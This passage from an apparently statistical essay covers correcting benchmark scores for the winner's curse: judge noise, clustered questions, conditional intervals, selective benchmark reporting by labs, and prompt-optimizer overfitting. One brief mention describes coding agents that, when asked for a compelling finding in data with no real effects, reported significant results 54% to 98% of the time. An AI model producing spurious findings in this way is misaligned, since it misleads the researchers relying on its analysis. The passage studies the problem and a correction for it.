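Studies disagree about how much judges matter, partly because the studies vary different things. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) found that sampling new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judges. But it reran the same panel of three judges, so it could not detect a preference that the panel shows every time. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared different judges on MT-Bench, a chat test, and attributed more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores to the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used a safety test and attributed 43.8% of the variance in ratings to overall differences between judges and 16.7% to disagreements about particular answers, the only one of these two sources that can change the winner.

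Measured judge noise can also be zero by accident. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were at first copies from a cache, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent.

### Several questions from one source

Questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage or several bugs from one code repository. If a model finds a passage hard, it tends to miss several of that passage's questions, so five questions on one passage carry less information than five on separate passages. With $V$ questions per group and a correlation of $\rho_g$ between marks in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of about

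$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho_g}.$$

With this adjustment, Miller's standard errors for Anthropic models were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which gives each math problem in ten languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a test with many variants of each school math problem, generated from a template. A small math model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.24 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

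Repositories matter much less on SWE-bench Verified, where the median within-repository correlation across 129 submissions was 0.034. This fits the earlier finding that resampling whole repositories barely changed the leader's adjustment. But drawing 40 tasks from two repositories still gave a standard deviation of 9.0 points, compared with 7.1 for 40 random tasks.

A test with only a few groups can't show how much groups vary. Qiu resampled whole repositories from the chosen tasks, and the resulting 95% intervals covered the full-test score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Estimating the within-group correlation from ten other submissions and widening the interval to match raised coverage to about 95%. A lab can do the same with question-by-question results from its earlier models.

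Whether to allow for differences between groups again depends on the claim. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500 by subject and difficulty. The naive interval's coverage was 58% when the mix of groups varied from draw to draw and 99% when the mix was fixed. Similarly, an interval needs to allow for differences between repositories if the claim is about software in general, but not if it is about new tasks from the same 12 repositories.

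The conditional interval also needs the covariances between candidates, and grouping affects those too. For candidates $a$ and $b$, let $e_{a,i}$ and $e_{b,i}$ be their marks on question $i$ minus their average marks. The grouped estimate is

$$\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(x_a,x_b)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\text{groups }g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}e_{a,i}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in g}e_{b,i}\Big),$$

and setting $a=b$ gives the variance of one score.

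Suppose the 500 questions came from 100 passages with five questions each, and $\rho_g$ is 0.2. The standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.3 points. If the differences between checkpoints cluster by passage just as strongly, the conditional interval at a correlation of 0.6 widens from 74.9–85.7% to about 69–86.7%. But if the same passages are hard for every checkpoint, the passage effects cancel out of the differences and the lower end of the interval hardly changes.

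### When the standard error is wrong

For a close lead, the distance from the winner's score to the lower end of the corrected interval is proportional to the variance. A standard error that is 20% too small shortens this distance by about 36%, since $0.8^2=0.64$, but shortens the naive interval by only 20%. In the running example with independent scores, the corrected lower end would rise from 64.4% to about 71%.

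Even five questions per passage with a within-passage correlation of 0.14 would cause an error of this size. On DROP, ignoring the grouping of questions by passage could shrink the distance to about a ninth of its correct length.

Estimating the variance harms the interval's coverage less than its length. If a standard error is 20% too small, a naive 95% interval for a candidate chosen in advance covers the truth 88% of the time. With the same error, the conditional interval covers the truth about 89% of the time when the winner's true score is far below the runner-up's observed score. The whole interval lies above the true score in about 9% of such wins instead of 2.5%, so most of the extra misses overstate the winner's score.

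### Plugging in an estimate

In practice, the analyst estimates the variances and covariances and uses the estimates in the formulas as if they were exact. Andrews and colleagues prove that this works in large samples, including with estimates that account for grouped data. Their result is *uniform*, meaning that one large enough sample size works for a wide range of true scores, including near ties.

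Without uniformity, the result would be of little use, because any fixed gap between the top checkpoints makes the winner clear on a long enough test. The uniform result also covers gaps that are small for the test's length, but it doesn't give the number of questions needed.

For right-or-wrong marks on 500 questions, the winner's own variance is easy to estimate. If the true score is 1.7 points below the observed one, the standard error is off by only about 4%. The covariance with the runner-up is harder to estimate because it depends on how many questions the two answer differently. A count of 59 disagreements has a standard deviation of about 7, so the distance to the interval's lower end has a typical error of about 12%. With nine disagreements, the error would be about a third.

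The correction does much worse when a lab estimates the noise from only a few total scores. Suppose it runs each candidate five times, averages the scores and estimates the noise from their spread. If the winner's true score is far below the runner-up's observed score, the lower end of the interval would be above that true score in about 12% of wins instead of 2.5%.

For normal data, a *truncated t distribution* can account for the estimated variance. For each supposed true score, the analyst also holds fixed the sum of the squared distances of the runs from that score. The winner's t-statistic then follows a t distribution cut off at the value it needed to win, whatever the unknown variance is. With $m$ runs, an estimated standard error $\hat\sigma$ for their average and a small lead $\ell$, the distance to the lower end of the 95% interval is approximately

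$$\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\ell}\times\frac{m-1}{2}\left(40^{2/(m-1)}-1\right).$$

As $m$ grows, this approaches the known-variance formula, with its factor of $\ln 40$.

| Runs per candidate | Distance to the lower end, relative to known variance | Length of an ordinary t interval, relative to known variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With three or five runs, the corrected interval has valid coverage but is nearly useless when the lead is small. Hundreds of question-level scores give a far better variance estimate than a few total scores, and the t correction then makes almost no difference.

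### Ties and perfect scores

When two candidates tie for first place, the winner's score equals the truncation point. The pivot $F$ is then zero for every true score, so none brings it up to 0.025 and there is no interval. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified are tied in this way. Among eight equally good checkpoints that each answer about 82% of 500 questions correctly, the top two would tie in about 8% of evaluations if their scores were independent, and in about 12% if the scores had a correlation of 0.6.

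Scores near 0% or 100% make the usual confidence intervals unreliable even without selection. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on shorter tests. If a model gets everything right, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point. Adjusting the standard error for grouped questions did not fix coverage on small tests. For independent questions, simple Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for percentages, performed well. These methods handle counts better, but they do not correct for selection.

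The normal approximation is more likely to fail in the conditional interval than in the naive one, because a small lead pushes the lower end far into the tail. In the running example, the calculation at a true score of 64.4% treats 412 right answers as more than ten standard errors above the mean. It also keeps the standard error at 1.7 points, although a checkpoint with that true score would have a standard error of 2.1 points. The normal curve may fit well near the winner's score and still be badly wrong that far into the tail.

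### An interval for counts

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) gives a way to use the exact distribution of counts. The p-value for the hypothesis that a candidate's true score is at most $\theta$ is the chance that a candidate with a true score of exactly $\theta$ would do at least as well as this one did. The winner has the smallest p-value. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then once the second-smallest is fixed, the smallest is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and that value. The ratio of the smallest to the second-smallest is therefore also uniform between 0 and 1. The lower end of the 95% interval is the $\theta$ at which this ratio equals 0.025.

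For normal scores with equal standard errors, this ratio equals the tail ratio in the truncated-normal formula, so the intervals agree. The argument also works for binomial counts and many other distributions. It requires that, when the tested hypothesis is true, p-values are never more concentrated at small values than at large ones. Sood proves that most standard tests meet this requirement, including F-tests that estimate an unknown variance.

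Counts move in whole steps, so their p-values are not exactly uniform. Sood's version smooths them by including a random fraction of the probability of the observed count. With that fraction set to one half and independent scores, the lower ends for the winner with 412 right answers are:

| Lead (questions) | Normal lower end | Binomial lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 10% |
| 2 | 56% | 42% |
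| 3 | 64% | 57% |

A simple approximation explains the difference. If the winner leads by $k$ questions,

$$\text{odds at the lower end}\approx\frac{\text{odds at the winner's score}}{40^{1/k}},$$

where the odds are the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The normal formula is a straight-line version of this relationship, and the two differ by less than a point once the lead reaches ten questions. Working with odds also keeps the interval between 0 and 100%. For a score of 50% and a lead of one question, the normal lower end would be −42%, while the binomial one is about 2%.

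The exact distribution removes impossible values, but the interval is still uninformative when the lead is small. Sood finds the same weakness with other distributions. In an analysis that modeled engine failure times as exponential, the conditional lower bound was zero in all 1,000 subsamples of two engines, while a simultaneous bound was always informative.

The method requires the lab's exact rule for choosing a winner, including how it breaks ties. Suppose the lab compares whole counts without using random fractions. The lower end of the fifth checkpoint's interval is 57% if it would have won a tie at 409, but 42% if it would have lost that tie and so needed at least 410 to win. Now suppose the winner has a perfect score of 500, the runner-up has 499, and ties go to the runner-up. Only 500 could have won, so a winning score of 500 gives no information about the true score. The interval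 runs from 0 to 100%, whereas the normal formula shrinks it to a point.

Sood breaks ties at random and shows that an earlier method for checking whether the winner is truly the best candidate makes too many errors when ties are possible. Random tie-breaking gives an interval for tied leaders, but its lower end is zero 97.5% of the time.

The binomial version also needs independent candidates, so it can't be applied directly to eight checkpoints that answer the same questions. Sood suggests that related methods can handle many kinds of correlated data, but they can't easily isolate the accuracy of one checkpoint when all the marks are correlated. An analyst therefore has to choose between modeling the exact distribution of the counts and modeling the correlation between candidates. In the running example, the correlation matters more. Using a correlation of 0.6 raises the lower end of the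 interval from 64.4% to 74.9%, while switching from normal to binomial lowers it from 64.4% to 57%. Including the correlation also keeps the lower end closer to the winner's score, where the normal approximation is more accurate.

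## What if the lab chose which tasks to report?

A lab that evaluates only one model can still select its results by testing the model on many tasks and reporting only the best scores. The truncated-normal interval can correct the average of those results for luck, but it covers the true gain on the reported tasks, and most readers want to know the gain on all the tasks the lab tested.

### The average of the best tasks

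Suppose a lab compares a new model with its old one on ten benchmarks, each with its own questions. The gains, in percentage points, are 4.1, 3.2, 2.6, 2.1, 1.6, 0.9, 0.4, −0.3, −1.0 and −1.6, each with a standard error of 1.5. The lab reports only the best four, which average 3.0. If the true gain were the same on every benchmark, the average of the best four would overstate it by 1.3 points on average.

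*Post-selection point and interval estimation of signal sizes in Gaussian samples* (Reid, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2014) describes the selection of the $k$ largest scores as a set of linear inequalities. The polyhedral lemma therefore applies to any weighted sum of the scores, including the average of the $k$ largest.

Call that average $A$, and let $x_{(k)}$ and $x_{(k+1)}$ be the worst reported gain and the best unreported one. As before, the analyst holds fixed everything that is independent of $A$. With independent tasks and equal standard errors, this means the unreported gains and the differences among the reported ones. If $A$ falls by one point, each reported gain then falls by one point and the unreported gains stay where they are. The same $k$ tasks remain on top until the worst of them meets the best unreported task, so the truncation point and standard error are

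$$L=A-\left(x_{(k)}-x_{(k+1)}\right),\qquad \operatorname{SE}(A)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

In the example, the gap is 2.1 − 1.6 = 0.5 points, so $L$ is 2.5. The standard error of the average is 1.5/√4 = 0.75. The naive interval runs from 1.5 to 4.5 points. The corrected estimate is 2.5 points, with a conditional interval from −1.3 to 4.4. Only the naive interval excludes zero.

The lower end of the interval is about $3.69\,\sigma^2/(k\times\text{gap})$ below the reported average, by the earlier formula for close leads. With four tasks, this distance is a quarter of what it would be for one task with the same gap. Even so, the lower end would have been about −18 if the fifth benchmark had shown a gain of 2.0 instead of 1.6.

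Real benchmarks differ in size, so their standard errors differ. A reported task with standard error $\sigma_i$ moves by $k\sigma_i^2/\sum\sigma^2$ points for each point of $A$, where the sum covers the reported tasks. The analyst divides each reported task's distance from the best unreported task by this rate and uses the smallest result as the gap, so a noisy task can set the cutoff even if it isn't the lowest-scoring one reported.

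The scores are more likely to be independent here than when checkpoints share one test, because separate benchmarks have separate questions. But they aren't independent if the claim is about a training method, since a lucky random seed can raise the scores on every benchmark.

The calculation also assumes that the lab chose to report exactly four tasks before it saw the results. If the lab instead ends its list where the gains drop sharply, it is choosing a large gap, and the formula gives an interval that is too short.

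### Reporting only gains above a threshold

Another common rule is to report every gain above some threshold, or every statistically significant one. The cutoff for each reported task is then the threshold. If the tasks are independent, results on the other tasks don't affect this cutoff. For an average of several reported tasks, the cutoff is the average minus the difference between the smallest reported gain and the threshold.

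Applied to the same ten results, the rules give very different intervals:

| Rule | Benchmarks reported | Average gain | Naive interval | Conditional interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best four | 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 | −1.3 to 4.4 |
| Gains of at least 2 points | 4 | 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 | −17.8 to 3.9 |
| Significant gains (above 2.94 points) | 2 | 3.65 | 1.6 to 5.7 | −12.4 to 5.3 |
| Everything | 10 | 1.2 | 0.3 to 2.1 | No correction needed |

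The first two rules pick the same four benchmarks, but the smallest gain among them is 0.5 points above one cutoff and 0.1 above the other. A reader who sees only the four published gains can't tell which interval is right.

The interval also depends on whether the lab would have reported losses. The benchmark with a gain of 3.2 points, just above the significance threshold, has a conditional interval of −28.8 to 5.3 if the lab reports only significant gains. If the lab would also have reported a significant loss, for example because it had committed to publishing both, the interval is −1.0 to 5.3, almost 28 points shorter. The lower limit rises because a model that was truly much worse on this benchmark would nearly always have produced a reportable loss rather than a narrow gain.

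Many procedures for testing several effects at once use thresholds that depend on the other results. In Holm's method, for example, each significant effect lowers the threshold for the next. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (Dzemski, Okui and Wang, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds the possible range of each significant effect under such rules, and applies it to more than 370 mutual funds. Computation would therefore not be a problem for a suite of ten or fifty benchmarks.

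### Intervals for several tasks at once

A lab may want an interval for each reported benchmark rather than one for their average. Under the best-four rule, each reported gain must exceed a cutoff of 1.6, the best unreported gain. The conditional interval is 0.1 to 7.0 for the best benchmark and −14.6 to 4.6 for the fourth.

Each of these intervals has 95% coverage on its own, but with four independent tasks, all four contain their true values in only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of such selections. Raising each interval's coverage to 98.7% restores joint coverage of 95%, but it lowers the fourth benchmark's lower end to about −21 and the best benchmark's to −1.2.

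Correlated scores also make the problem harder to compute. The reported scores then follow a multivariate normal distribution cut off by several sloping boundaries, and the analyst can't treat each score separately. Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh (2024), in *Inference on Multiple Winners with Applications to Economic Mobility*, derive an exact joint conditional method, but it requires a difficult numerical integration for every combination of possible true values. Four tasks with 100 trial values each would require 100 million integrations. An interval for the average avoids this because it involves only one unknown number.

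Recent methods for several winners give up conditional coverage and require only that all the reported intervals contain their true values at once 95% of the time, averaged over the possible selections. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, widen the intervals according to how many tasks had a serious chance of making the list. In the example, their intervals extend 4.2 points on each side, so the fourth benchmark gets −2.1 to 6.3. The lower end is far better than −21, but the interval is no shorter than a simultaneous interval for all ten benchmarks. A task adds less to the width only when it trails the lowest-scoring reported task by more than four times the interval's half-width, or about 17 points here.

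Petrou-Zeniou and Shaikh use a small part of the 5% error allowance to bound the true differences between tasks. They then calculate how large the error could plausibly be for any task included in the list. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were up to 27% shorter than simultaneous ones. They also returned to the JOBSTART training sites and found that selection still couldn't explain the failed replication, even if the researchers had chosen sites by statistical significance.

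These joint methods are a poor way to get an interval for the average. Averaging the endpoints of the four intervals from Zrnic and Fithian's method gives −1.2 to 7.2, which is wider than the conditional interval for the average, −1.3 to 4.4.

### The gain on the whole suite

Across all ten benchmarks in the example, the average gain is 1.2 points, less than half the corrected estimate of 2.5 for the best four. The correction removes only luck, and the model may really be better on those four benchmarks than on the other six.

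Adding questions to the benchmarks would not remove this difference. If each benchmark had a million questions and the gains came out the same, the conditional interval would shrink to a very narrow range around 3.0 points, but the average gain over the suite would still be 1.2.

The reported results put an upper bound on the suite average. None of the six unreported gains can exceed 1.6, so the observed average over all ten benchmarks is at most 2.2. But the results give no useful lower bound. The interval for the best four would be the same if the new model had lost 10 points on each of the last five benchmarks.

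*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of datasets can change a method's rank. It compared thirteen forecasting methods on every possible small set of benchmark datasets. With four datasets, which is typical for papers in that field, 46% of the methods came first on at least one set and 77% came in the top three. With six datasets, 77% could still reach the top three. Some of these datasets contain thousands of series, so much of the variation in rank probably reflects real differences in what each method does well.

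Even a worthless method can look good if a researcher chooses which datasets to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of each series before comparing it with others. It beat the standard method on all twenty hand-picked datasets, but was no better across the full archive. The paper notes that an outsider can hardly ever tell whether a researcher chose a subset before or after seeing the results.

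### What labs report

Model developers choose their own lists of benchmarks. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed 39 model releases by six developers between October 2025 and October 2026 and found 26 different public coding benchmarks. Terminal-Bench appeared in 34 of the releases, SWE-bench Pro in 20 and SWE-bench Verified in 16. Another 14 benchmarks each appeared in only one developer's releases. This doesn't prove that anyone hid a bad result, since some benchmarks came out partway through the year and developers may never have run the others they didn't report.

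A lab may also drop a test for ordinary reasons. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no scores for MMLU or MATH-500, on which the strongest models are already close to the maximum. It adds that developers may leave out a benchmark because of cost or for strategic reasons. Even an innocent omission can raise the average gain. A model that already scores 97% on a test can improve by at most 3 points, so dropping that test removes a small gain from the average.

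According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI ran SWE-bench Verified on a fixed set of 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it had validated on its own infrastructure. If the company chose these tasks for technical reasons and not by their results, there is no winner's curse to correct. The missing tasks still matter for comparisons with other developers, because a score of 60% on the 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 57.2% to 61.8% on all 500.

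Meta's Llama 4 is a more serious case. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. The average of such a table doesn't describe any model that someone can use. Picking the best variant on each benchmark also inflates the scores. With four equally good and independent variants, it overstates each score by about one standard error on average. Averaging over ten benchmarks shrinks the standard error but not this bias, so the average would be too high by more than three of its own standard errors.

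There is some evidence that selective reporting has little effect overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' general capability separately from benchmarks that leading labs report and from benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. For comparison, the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. But the analysis used only 19 benchmarks. It also counted a benchmark as reported if any one of eight labs had published a score on it, so it would probably miss a lab that left out a bad result on a test that other labs report.

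*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to account for missing scores in an archive of published results, using a standard method that models each score together with the decision to report it. Eight of the 13 fits failed because the estimated correlation went to the most extreme value the model allows. The other five gave conflicting results on whether researchers tend to report results that are better or worse than expected. The method needs data on something that affects whether a result is reported but not the result itself, such as a conference's page limit, and the archive had none.

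A reader who doesn't have the missing scores can at least use a list of benchmarks that the lab did not choose alone. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the headline tables from five developers' release reports and kept only the benchmarks that at least two of them cited. This removes benchmarks that only one developer chose to report, but the list might still omit a test on which every developer's model does badly.

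## What if the search was adaptive or undisclosed?

The truncated-normal interval requires the analyst to specify the selection event. This is easy for eight saved checkpoints, because the list is fixed before the test and the highest score wins. But a prompt optimizer generates each new prompt based on how earlier ones scored, often on the same questions. If an early prompt had answered one fewer question correctly, the optimizer might have dropped it and never produced the later prompts derived from it. So the analyst can't simply lower the winner's score and hold the other candidates fixed.

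Neufeld and colleagues warn that this kind of correction is unlikely to work for an ad hoc, unrecorded search. A recorded search can sometimes be corrected for, but the runner-up's score may no longer set the cutoff.

### How a search moves the cutoff

*Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) studies searches that use earlier results to decide what to test next. Its smallest example, restated in terms of prompts, has two steps. A lab first measures prompt A's gain over its current prompt, with a standard error of 1 point. If the gain is negative, the lab tests prompt B next, and otherwise it tests prompt C. A's measured gain is −0.2 points, so the lab tests B and measures a gain of −1.0, which makes A the better of the two.

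If the lab had planned to test B all along, the first prompt would have won with any gain above −1.0, and its conditional interval would run from −5.0 to 1.7 points, assuming independent errors. But the lab would have tried C instead if the gain had been zero or more, and nobody knows how C would have scored. The analyst can therefore compare the result only with gains between −1.0 and 0, which changes the interval to −4.3 to 18.3. The observed gain is just below the upper cutoff, so it is compatible with a very high true gain, just as a narrow win is compatible with a very low true score.

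Shared questions cause a similar problem in a loop that always keeps the better prompt. Suppose the winner with 412 right answers and the runner-up with 409 came from such a loop, their scores have a correlation of 0.6, and the winner's ancestor beat a rival by one question in an early round. For each extra percentage point the winner scores, the ancestor's score tends to rise by 0.5 points and the rival's by 0.7. If the winner had scored 1 percentage point higher, the rival would have caught up with the ancestor, and the loop could have taken another path. The winner's score therefore has an upper cutoff at 83.4%, which widens the interval from 74.9–85.7% to 75.0–93.3%. Any close decision in the loop can set a cutoff, even one between two prompts that finished far from the top.

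### A loop that rewrites its own instructions

Hu and Tang measured how much such loops overstate their progress. A language model starts with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round it reads the current instruction and four of its own mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores them on the same selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions every round, and keeps the best version if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured the instructions' actual accuracy on another 600 questions that the loop never uses for selection.

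Their statistical model splits the measured gain of version $k$ into three parts:

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is an error that all four versions share because the loop compares them with the same current instruction, and $\eta_k$ is the version's own error. If the current instruction scored above its true level on these questions by chance, all four gains look too small. The shared error affects whether the loop accepts the highest-scoring version, but not which version that is.

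On fresh questions, the best version's average overstatement follows the formula given earlier for the Chatbot Arena variants, with the spread of the true gains as $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and the spread of the versions' own errors as $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$. The loop adds a second filter by accepting only positive measured gains. Suppose a single new version is worse by one standard error. Its measured gain is right on average across all cases, but when the loop accepts it, the measured gain exceeds the true gain by an average of 1.53 standard errors. This filter matters because most new versions are harmful. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the instruction they would have replaced, depending on the model and task.

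To make predictions, the model also needs the average and spread of the true gains, which Hu and Tang took from separate pilot runs. The table compares the predicted and observed overstatements, in points, for versions that the loop accepted:

| Selection questions | First round, observed | First round, predicted | Later choices, observed | Later choices, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
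| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The close match at 16 questions is an average over only 21 choices, and some of the individual predictions were much too high or much too low. For the smaller model on TREC, a test of sorting questions into 50 types, the predicted overstatement was 5.9 points and the actual overstatement was 1.9. On Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' messages, the prediction was 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9.

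In the later choices, the loop compared new versions with an instruction it had already selected on the same questions. These choices overstated their gains by about half the predicted amount. Hu and Tang suggest this is due to an effect they call lock-in, in which the current instruction won partly by luck, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. They did not test this explanation directly.

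Smaller errors at each step add up, because each choice widens the gap between the loop's own score and its real accuracy by exactly the amount of its overstatement. With 16 questions, 32 runs made 69 choices in total, which widened the gap by about 14 points per run. Correcting only the last choice would miss most of that increase.

The main experiment was pre-registered and covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs for each size of selection set. The final selection score exceeded accuracy on the 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised their selection scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Stricter rules for accepting a new version, including a significance test, did not produce better instructions overall than keeping whichever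 version scored higher.

### Two widely used prompt optimizers

The same problem appears in GEPA and MIPROv2, two optimizers that developers use to improve prompts automatically. GEPA rewrites a prompt after examining its mistakes on training questions. It scores its candidates on the same validation questions again and again, and the top scorer becomes the final prompt. MIPROv2 first proposes a fixed pool of instructions and then searches among them. Hu and Tang compared the gains on the questions used for selection with the real gains on 600 other questions, in points:

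| Search | Task | Reported, 16 questions | Real | Reported, 256 questions | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, from a good instruction | TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, from a good instruction | Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, from one sentence | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, from one sentence | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, from a good prompt | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
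| GEPA, from a good prompt | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, from one sentence | TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, from one sentence | Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The optimizers use these scores internally. The table shows what happens if a lab copies the validation score into a report, a problem that *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also addresses. It doesn't show that GEPA's published gains are wrong, because GEPA's developers report accuracy on separate test sets.

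Searching for longer made the reported gain a less reliable estimate of the real gain. In new GEPA runs on TREC with 16 questions and more than twice the budget, the reported gain was 45.0 points and the real gain was 18.5. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the statistical model predicted. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA uses the validation set both to build its pool of candidates and to pick the winner.

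In three of MIPROv2's ten runs with 16 questions, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the starting prompt. The usual truncated-normal interval doesn't exist for a tie.

### An audit on 64 unused questions

Hu and Tang's remedy is to score the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the loop's reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average. Scoring on the 64 unused questions removed this bias and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

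The average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so an error of 5.7 points is still large. Doubling the audit to 128 questions would reduce the error to 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take a few hundred questions. A small audit can also be less accurate than the loop's own report, even though only the audit is unbiased. For loops with 256 selection questions, the report had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for a 64-question audit.

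A correction that requires fewer resources uses the loop's own records to shrink each accepted gain according to how much the four versions' scores vary by chance. It removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. It can't detect the error all the versions share, which builds up when the loop reuses its questions.

### When every step is on record

Nishino's team avoids the need for fresh questions by conditioning on the entire search path as well as the final choice. As in the polyhedral lemma, the analyst varies only the target's observed value and finds which values would have led to the same decisions at every step. The observed value then follows a normal distribution restricted to those values, which may form several separate ranges.

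In simulations with two standard search methods and up to 100 steps, the corrected 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage. Intervals that ignored the search path had lower coverage. The corrected intervals were wider, as expected.

The method requires a finite list of options to search and normal noise with a variance that is known or estimated from separate data. Every decision in the search must be describable by linear inequalities in the scores, and the rules for ties and any random choices must be set in advance. MIPROv2 comes fairly close to meeting these requirements because its pool of instructions is fixed before the search starts.

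A keep-if-better loop could also qualify in principle, since each of its decisions compares scores. The lab would have to save every prompt's marks on every question and estimate how all the scores vary together. The mistakes it shows the model would also have to come from separate questions, as in Hu and Tang's main runs. If the model sees its mistakes on the selection questions, each new prompt depends on individual answers, and score comparisons no longer describe the search's path.

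If nobody recorded the decisions but the lab drew new questions for every round, an ordinary interval from the last round alone is valid, provided that before that round the lab had chosen what to estimate and when to stop. Chen and Andrews (2023) show this in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*. They also prove that no method with conditional coverage can do better unless it assumes something about how the lab made its choices. If the choices depended only on differences between candidates, the earlier rounds contribute one more usable number, which reflects the overall level of the scores.

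However, using new questions in every round may make the search itself worse. In a small experiment by Hu and Tang, with three runs per condition, new questions lowered the final real gain from 21.3 points to 14.4.

### Rerunning a search that nobody can describe

Another approach treats the search as a black box and reruns it to see how often the choice stays the same. *Inference after black box selection* (2019) reruns the search on slightly altered data, and *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor, 2022) reruns it on resampled data. Both assume that the choice depends on the data only through a few summary statistics that the analyst picks.

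Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, drop that assumption for AI agents that analyze data. They asked four agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, and the agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. To correct a reported p-value $p$, the researchers rerun the agent on small random parts of the data. Let $a_1$ be how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis gives a p-value of at most $p$, and $a_0$ how often it does so otherwise. The corrected p-value is

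$$\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}.$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.01 and the agent picks the analysis in 60% of favourable cases and 30% of the others, the corrected value is about 0.02. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to close to 5%.

Reruns are slow. In some of these experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. The method also requires a fixed prompt, with no human changing the instructions after seeing results, and an agent that makes the same choice reasonably often. It could suit an agent that picks among eight checkpoints or ten benchmarks. A prompt optimizer would rarely write the same winning prompt twice, so its reruns would produce almost no matching choices to count.

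### What a lab has to disclose

Each correction needs different information:

| Correction | What the lab has to disclose |
|---|---|
| Conditional interval, fixed candidates | Every candidate's marks on every question, the selection rule and how it breaks ties |
| Conditional interval, recorded search | The same for every candidate the search created, plus each decision, the random choices and the information the search used |
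| Rerunning the search | The complete search system in working order, its instructions and the questions |
| Bootstrap adjustment, such as RULER | Every candidate's marks on every question |
| Simultaneous interval | The winner's score, its standard error and the number of candidates on a list fixed in advance |
| Audit on unused questions | The winner's and baseline's marks on those questions, and evidence that the search never used them |

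Disclosing only some of the scores can mislead readers. If the list is fixed and there is only a lower cutoff, including a hidden candidate can raise the cutoff but never lower it. Suppose the lab with eight checkpoints published only its winner and a checkpoint five points behind. Treating the scores as independent, a reader would calculate an interval of 78.9% to 85.7%, but the full list gives 64.4% to 85.3%.

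Readers often can't learn even the number of candidates, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena.

### What a reader can still work out

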